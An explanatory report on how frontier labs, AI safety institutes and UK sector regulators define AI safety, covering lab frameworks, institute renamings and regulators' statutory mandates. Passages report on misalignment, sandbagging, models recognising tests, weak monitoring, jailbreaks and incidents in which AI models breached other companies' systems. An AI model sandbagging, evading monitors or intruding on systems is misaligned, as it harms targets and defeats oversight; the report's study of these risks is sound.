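# Who Defines AI Safety: Sector Regulators, Learned Societies and Frontier Labs

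## Two meanings of AI safety and the bodies behind them

"AI safety" is the common name for work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but institutions differ over which harms it covers. The companies that build the most capable models mostly mean rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The public bodies that supervise medicine, finance and other industries mean the harms named in their own laws, such as an injury to a patient or a payment system failure. Governments officially backed both meanings in early November 2023 and have been moving the boundary between them ever since.

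A general-purpose AI model can be used for many different tasks. A hospital might use one to summarise patients' records, while a bank uses the same model to check transactions and write software. Before release, the safety team at the company that built the model wants to know whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, find and exploit flaws in computer networks, or deceive the people who supervise it. These questions are about what the model can do regardless of who uses it, and the team can ask them before the hospital or the bank signs a contract.

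A medicines regulator first asks whether a model is being sold as a tool for diagnosis or treatment. If it is, the regulator asks how often its summaries omit an allergy, whether this happens more with some patients than with others, and who is told when a patient is harmed. A central bank would ask how many banks rely on the same model, whether a fault could hit all of them at once, and whether payments would continue if the supplier withdrew it. Good answers to one set of questions are weak evidence about the others. For example, a model might refuse every request about pathogens but omit a penicillin allergy from a summary, or summarise records perfectly but also be very good at breaking into networks.

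### The bodies and their hold on the term

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The frontier moves as models improve, so the term has no fixed technical cut-off. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no minimum for size or computing power. A lab influences what "safety" means because it has the model first. Its staff largely decide what to test and how much to publish, and they write the company's release rules, including the capability thresholds at which it promises stronger safeguards.

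A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry or activity. British examples include the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and, in its supervision of banks and payment systems, the Bank of England. The law gives each regulator a mandate, the objectives and powers that determine which harms it may act on. Within that mandate, its interpretation of "safe" is binding, and companies that ignore it may lose a licence or have to withdraw a product. The regulator can do little more than publish an opinion on matters outside its mandate.

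Learned societies have no such powers. They are membership bodies of scholars or professionals that issue evidence, standards and advice, such as a national academy like the Royal Society or a medical royal college. They try to shape the meaning of "safety" indirectly, by advising ministers and regulators who consult them and by telling their own members what good practice is.

A domain harm is a harm defined by the sector in which it occurs, such as a missed diagnosis or an unfair loan refusal. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, economic devastation or lasting loss of human control. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define this second category more narrowly. They group catastrophic with existential risks, require that the consequences be widespread and hard to reverse, and list the main cases as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication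 and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Size alone does not separate the two categories. The failure of a national payment system would hurt millions of people but is still a domain harm, because a central bank has a legal duty to prevent it. If severe enough, the same failure could also be a catastrophe.

### A research term before 2023

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the worry about very large harms to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate the people who built them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) dates the rise of "AI safety" as the name of a field to the mid-2000s, when a small research community was discussing how to keep hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence controllable and in line with human values. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose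 lead author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, connected the term more closely to working systems. It discusses accidents in machine learning, such as when a system damages something while pursuing its goal or when people cannot supervise it closely enough, and treats protection against malicious attackers as a related but separate field.

People who studied discrimination, privacy or faulty products mostly worked elsewhere and used other names for their work. Wang points to scholars and advocacy groups who, well before chatbots were common, had spent years documenting how automated welfare and hiring systems disadvantaged women, minorities and the poor. Device makers and their regulators had their own engineering tradition, in which safety means keeping risk below an acceptable level during a product's normal use.

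The separation was never complete. In 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose first principle was "Safe and Effective Systems". The *Blueprint* counted discrimination and bias among the harms that a safe system avoids. Wang compares it with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill's sponsors wanted to stop certain models from causing mass casualties or very large financial damage. Wang observes that a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociologist's term for an idea that lets different communities work together without agreeing on its exact meaning.

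### Bletchley and the speech in London

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The signatories noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and affirmed that fairness, privacy and bias needed attention. They then singled out "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They were most concerned about deliberate misuse and failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The work programme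 at the end of the declaration dealt with frontier risk, while the commitment on everyday harms was limited to an acknowledgement and a general promise of cooperation.

Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave a different account at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that cyberattacks and AI-made bioweapons could endanger humanity and called for global action on them. She then described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the people who suffered them. She therefore defined AI safety as having to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk",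 from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

Some of the measures in the speech matched the wider definition. Harris announced a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, which is domain harm in the strict sense, and a duty on AI developers to give the government their safety test results. She also reminded the companies that consumer protection and privacy law already applied to them. The Bletchley signatories had mentioned several of the harms she listed, but she called bias and wrongful imprisonment AI safety issues, with the authority of the government that has most of the frontier labs in its jurisdiction. People have argued since then about whether this wider use of the term helps or hurts.

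### Two institutes

The British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute that week. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, told a House of Lords committee that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the UK's institute on 26 October. It made permanent the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had set up earlier in the year. Harris announced the American institute in her speech, to create rigorous standards for testing models, and the administration placed it inside the Commerce Department, as Bloomberg News reported in *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023).

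Both are public bodies, but they test frontier models much as a lab's own safety team does and lack a regulator's power to forbid anything, so neither fits the categories above. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

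The same paper set out four areas for early testing:

- abilities that could help criminals or hostile states, including in cybercrime, chemistry and biology
- effects on society, among them biased outputs, privacy harms, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards built into a model
- loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

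So although the British institute came out of a summit on frontier AI, its programme included much of the Harris list from the start. For the second area, its founders planned to build on work by existing British groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

### New names in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's announcement, linked the new name to the risk of AI being used for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

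Kyle insisted that the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described security as its focus from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which had made bias and discrimination part of one of the four testing areas. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected on this ground, telling The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government risked failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle. Hogarth may still have been right about where most of the staff's effort had gone, since a published scope is a poor guide to how a team spends its time.

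Ten days later, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle explained that his department would handle bias elsewhere, through a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, the checking of systems by outside parties. He also returned to a subject missing from the February press release, writing that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with it. The institute's stated remit therefore still covered loss of control but no longer covered bias.

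The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had too long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for back doors in foreign systems, compare American models with those of rivals, and resist foreign regulation that it judged burdensome. The list of tasks does not include bias or loss of control. The words "such as" leave some room for other dangers, though "demonstrable"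 is hard to apply to a danger that nobody has yet seen in full.

"Security" was also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues use "AI security" for a system's resistance to deliberate attacks, such as stealing the model or corrupting its training data, and "AI safety" for preventing harm that nobody intended. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on roughly that meaning of security but not on a single meaning of safety. The two governments instead meant protecting the nation and its citizens from people who use AI against them. A model that resists every attack could still be a security problem in that sense if an authorized user asked it for help with a weapon.

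### Where the institutes stand in late 2026

The British institute still uses its 2025 name, the AI Security Institute. It describes itself as a research institution within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Kyle's changes gave it no legal power over any company.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting head. A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start.

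By then the White House had given an important part of the testing to national security agencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, these agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and developers who take part are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they first release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised this arrangement in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because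 no outside party can catch mistakes. The scheme is voluntary. The order disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework's details in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. In September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI's 2025 remit covered only unclassified evaluations, so an intelligence agency now makes, in secret, the most consequential judgement about a new American model's hacking ability.

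Neither country has asked its institute to look for problems like the missing allergy or the unfair loan refusal. In Britain that work falls largely to the sector regulators. In 2024 the government asked them to set out how they were handling AI under existing laws.

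## How frontier labs define and test for safety

A frontier lab explains what it means by safety in a document usually called a frontier safety framework. The company names the disasters it worries about, describes the abilities that would let a model contribute to them, and lists what it will do once a model has those abilities. The three most important frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). They began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

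### From a feared disaster to a release decision

A lab begins by choosing its risk areas. OpenAI has published the most explicit test for this. It tracks a capability only if the harm that could follow is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability must meet all five criteria, as the news site The Decoder points out. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet them. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for abilities it cannot yet measure well, such as a model copying itself without permission or deliberately doing badly in a test (sandbagging).

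The lab then writes a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers a person or small group with roughly undergraduate-level training in science. They might jailbreak the model (trick it past its refusals) or benefit from the theft of its weights (the numbers that make it up). Anthropic has a separate threat model for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes.

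The lab derives a capability threshold from each threat model. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for the novice group when it can significantly help them make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for the well-funded team when it can replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon. Anthropic assumes there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. OpenAI has two levels in each tracked area, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

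A model could reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or the pace of AI progress could double, with automated research as a plausible main cause. Progress compounds, so doubling the pace means squaring a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective scale by 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so the threshold requires roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a single year. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also excluded the case in which AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

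Evaluation, the step where staff check whether a model has crossed a threshold, is the least standardised. Anthropic used to fix its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because predefined tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. At the same time, it dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer below the threshold because it concluded that the science was too immature to determine the right size. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar mix of early-warning tests and a broader assessment, which ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

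A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. To guard against novices using its models to make weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, together with controls on who may bypass them and protection against theft of the weights. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it built an automated system to attack its own classifiers and compared the results with what those outsiders found between April and September 2026. It marked this goal as completed in October, three months early. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical, since a Critical model could do damage inside the company.

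At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too. At OpenAI, an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. No regulator has a veto under any of the three frameworks.

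### Three meanings of severe harm

The frameworks have similar steps but differ over which disasters count and how large they must be.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; automated AI research together with misalignment |
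| Term and meaning | "Catastrophic risk": the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | "Severe harm": mass casualties or very large economic loss | "Severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models |
| Number or yardstick | For novel weapons only: consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability levels worded in qualitative terms |

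An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but its death toll would be a tiny fraction of the millions killed by COVID-19. Anthropic applies the comparison with the pandemic only to novel weapons. Elsewhere it uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the word's plain meaning, and it covers legal definitions in separate documents.

The labs' coverage differs most on cybersecurity, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. Coverage also differs on manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. A lab's own documents can therefore differ on which risks count as severe.

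### Why the labs chose this scope

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most. Anthropic likewise prefers to focus its policy on the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority, and says it addresses other concerns through other work, including its usage policy and its research on social effects.

This choice is persuasive largely because some harms can't be undone. A bank that wrongly refuses loans can correct its software and compensate the applicants, and its regulator can write a better rule. But nobody can recall a released pathogen, or stolen model weights that criminals have copied. Most safety regulation has improved by learning from accidents, but the accidents the labs are trying to deal with might leave no chance to learn.

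Labs also have a practical reason to test for dangerous capabilities. Because a lab has the model first, it can practise upstream safety, which means judging the model before its uses are known. At that stage the lab has no patients' records, does not know how a ward is staffed and often does not know who the customers will be. Whether a model can help to make a weapon depends much less on such details.

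The main gap follows from the use of capability thresholds. A model crosses these thresholds when it becomes too good at something dangerous, whereas a model that omits a penicillin allergy from a medical summary is not good enough. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but would look more dangerous under all three frameworks. The frameworks also don't add up small harms. A million slightly unfair decisions, each reversible, might do more damage than one large fraud without approaching any threshold. Labs do work on some of these problems, including users' mental health, under other policies.

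OpenAI's five criteria also exclude some large dangers. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it moves abilities such as sandbagging and evading safeguards to the research list. These abilities could make all the other tests unreliable, since a model that hides what it can do may pass them.

### The rewrites of 2026

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses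 its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to delaying a model if it has a clear lead in building one that crosses the automated research threshold and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. In April, it added that it might pause in other cases too. The policy also includes new duties, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months.

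Criticism peaked in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement against Anthropic the day before the company's stock market listing. The organisers accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about the danger, and cited the February change. Hiscott and Hendrycks report more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

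Some evidence suggests that labs will slow down without a binding promise. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Because of the February change, outsiders have less to hold Anthropic to if it decides not to slow down next time.

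Google DeepMind's changes attracted less attention. The April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, merged misalignment with automated AI research and introduced a stricter security standard. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered it an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

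In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework now that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a Critical level of hacking ability. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Financial Times had just reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

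### One test result and one rating

OpenAI's Astra is the best recent example of how test results become a rating. Based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It ran more evaluations and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In OpenAI's summary, a Critical model with the right tools and access can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

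The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided an outside check three months later. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a small, weakly defended range. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency.

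The hardest of these has stronger security controls and no deliberate weak point. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

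The results fit OpenAI's definition of a Critical model well on two points, since the models worked alone and did original security research to get in. The evidence is weaker on the requirement that targets be well protected, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. A single range also cannot show that a model would succeed against many different systems, so the rating still depends partly on OpenAI's internal tests.

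The rating measures ability, which is only one part of risk. AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what could happen if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights, not what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The same result from an Anthropic model would not cross any threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, though Anthropic could still restrict the model on other grounds. The policy, which sets out how Anthropic defines catastrophic risk, does not list this ability separately, while OpenAI puts it in its highest danger category.

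### How well the method holds up

Outsiders have examined both the labs' frameworks and how labs apply them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted which elements appear in the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and policy updates, nine address how often to test, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only seven deal with elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, without which a dangerous model can look harmless. The count does not measure how good the commitments are.

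*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified which model capabilities would make them pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

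These scores predate the 2026 rewrites and are affected by the standard used. Anthropic thinks fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for future models, and that a developer should instead make a strong argument for safety in whatever form the evidence allows. This is a fair objection to checklists, but Anthropic's approach makes the outcome depend on who judges the argument.

METR had a chance to judge a lab's safety argument in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It says that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed. It adds that monitoring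 and other controls should catch most of what remains. The report also lists weak points in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

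This reassurance is short-lived because, if limited ability keeps the risk low, the argument weakens with each stronger model. Developers will then have to rely on safeguards that METR does not yet trust to keep the risk low. The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

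Anthropic has responded mainly by giving evaluators more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that the company could not veto publication of their analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). OpenAI responded to doubts about its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, which describes several layers of protection: sandboxes that confine models during research, close monitoring when staff use them, and blocking safeguards after release.

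More access has not given the public much more to check. METR saw extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published in November. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It added that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, even for people who had read it. Cotra sees a deeper problem in that companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify or refute.

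METR also used its access to check the threshold for automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told the US securities regulator that the company had met it, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based that conclusion on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, meeting the threshold requires extra work on security, monitoring and reporting. Anthropic would have to delay development only if its safeguards fell short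 and it had either clear evidence that no rival was close or strong evidence that every close rival had its own risks under control.

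## How a regulator's legal duty decides what counts as harm

Legislation sets a sector regulator's mandate, and the regulator can't change it. Its staff have to work out from the wording of the law whether a particular failure of an AI system falls within that mandate. A frontier lab, by contrast, chooses which risks its safety policy covers and can change the list, as OpenAI did when it stopped tracking persuasion.

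### From statute to enforcement

Legislation sets out in five steps what counts as harm for a regulator. It gives the regulator an objective and names the harms that count against it. It then sets the regulatory perimeter, which defines the firms, products and activities the regulator may supervise. It specifies what evidence the regulator can demand, and from whom. Finally, it sets penalties. A harm excluded at any step may still be serious, but the regulator can do little about it.

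The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the objective of making people in the UK safer online. The Act applies to platforms where users share content, search engines and pornography sites. It covers two kinds of harm, illegal content and legal content that is harmful to children. In February 2026 Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that misleading content falls within Ofcom's remit only if it amounts to a crime (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). An AI-generated fake video of a politician posted on a social network could count as foreign interference in British democracy, which is one such crime, but Ofcom would need at least reasonable grounds to link the video to a foreign actor.

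If a British prankster made the same video and broke no law, Ofcom could not act to protect adults from it, however many of them believed it. Breeze said that Parliament chose this deliberately and that he knew of no other British body that regulates such content. The video might do voters the same damage in both cases, but Ofcom would count only the first as a harm.

The Act's scope causes separate problems. Breeze told the committee that some AI chatbots and image generators are not clearly covered, because Parliament wrote the Act to regulate particular types of service. Ofcom could investigate the chatbot Grok on X because X is a platform where users share content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can impose large fines or ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to a service. As of February, it had not yet asked a court for such an order.

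A regulator also needs staff to carry out its mandate. Ofcom employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law across the whole economy, has had the same £17.1 million budget for about a decade. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that this amounted to a 35% cut and that, on bias, the commission lacked capacity more than legal powers.

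### One principle, six readings

The UK has run something close to a natural experiment on how much the underlying law matters, because a 2023 government white paper gave all regulators the same five principles for AI. The first, "safety, security and robustness", calls for AI systems to work reliably and safely throughout their lives, with continual checks for risks. The other four concern transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge harmful decisions. The government confirmed this approach in February 2024 in its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, but did not write the principles into law.

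That month ministers asked a first group of regulators to explain how they were applying the principles. The UK government's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* (2024) set a deadline of 30 April. The next day the government published *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), with 13 replies from bodies as different as the Bank of England and the exams regulator Ofqual.

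The MHRA, the medicines regulator, replied with *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024). Ofcom (2024) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) also published full plans. Goodwin's *The FCA’s AI Update* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the reply of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. Smulian's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* quotes the main passages of the equality regulator's reply. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, has since updated its statement but still relies on the same 1974 Act.

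| Regulator | What "safety, security and robustness" became | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (MHRA) | A product with a medical purpose must meet device standards, and its maker must monitor it and report incidents | The manufacturer |
| Financial conduct (FCA, from Goodwin) | Firms must act with due skill, care and diligence, control their risks and withstand disruption | The authorised firm |
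| Communications (Ofcom) | Online services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal or harmful content; telecoms companies must protect their networks | The platform or network operator |
| Workplace (HSE, current wording) | Whoever creates a risk must assess it and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Mainly the employer, and suppliers of workplace machinery |
| Nuclear (ONR) | An operator must justify each safety claim it makes for an AI system, in proportion to how much depends on it | The site operator, even if a supplier built the system |
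| Equality (EHRC, from Smulian) | AI must not lead to breaches of equality or human rights law | Employers, service providers and public bodies |

The regulators' readings of the principles differ in substance. A nuclear operator that runs an AI system alongside conventional controls may only have to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. If the AI performed a critical safety function itself, ONR would expect the operator to explain far more about how it works. In April 2024 no British civil nuclear operator was using AI for such a function. The EHRC, by contrast, regarded fairness as the principle behind its work and complained that the principles as a whole put too little emphasis on equality, according to Whittaker's *Regulating AI*. It promised to include the principles in its enforcement but said it could not afford to write guidance on them.

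Some of this variation was built in, because the government had told regulators to apply the principles within their existing remits. But the common wording also had little effect. The MHRA found that its current regulations "map well" to the principles, and ONR cited research it had commissioned that found its approach fundamentally sound. These were self-assessments, and a regulator has reasons to tell ministers that its rules work. Even so, the principles had no legal force, so they could not have given any regulator a new harm to act on.

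The government's 2024 account of AI risk covered more than these replies did. Kerr-Shaw and Adams note in *UK Regulators Publish Approaches to AI Regulation in Financial Services* that the February response grouped the risks into societal harms, misuse and autonomy (including loss of control). None of the laws behind the six readings names autonomy as a harm. Ofcom came closest to the labs' concerns when it listed AI-written malware as a threat, which it could do because it already had a legal duty to make telecoms companies secure their networks.

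### What has replaced the 2024 plans

Ofcom has moved furthest. It wrote its 2024 plan around the five principles, but its current plan, Ofcom (2026), responds to a government request to show how regulators support economic growth. Ofcom says it has "a bias against intervention" and steps in where it has a specific statutory duty. Even so, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, it worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to warn communications companies about frontier AI. The labs' cybersecurity concern had thus become a telecoms concern without any change to the definition of harm. Ofcom also expects new powers to protect users under recent legislation on crime and on children, and new responsibilities for data centres under a bill that was still before Parliament when it wrote the plan.

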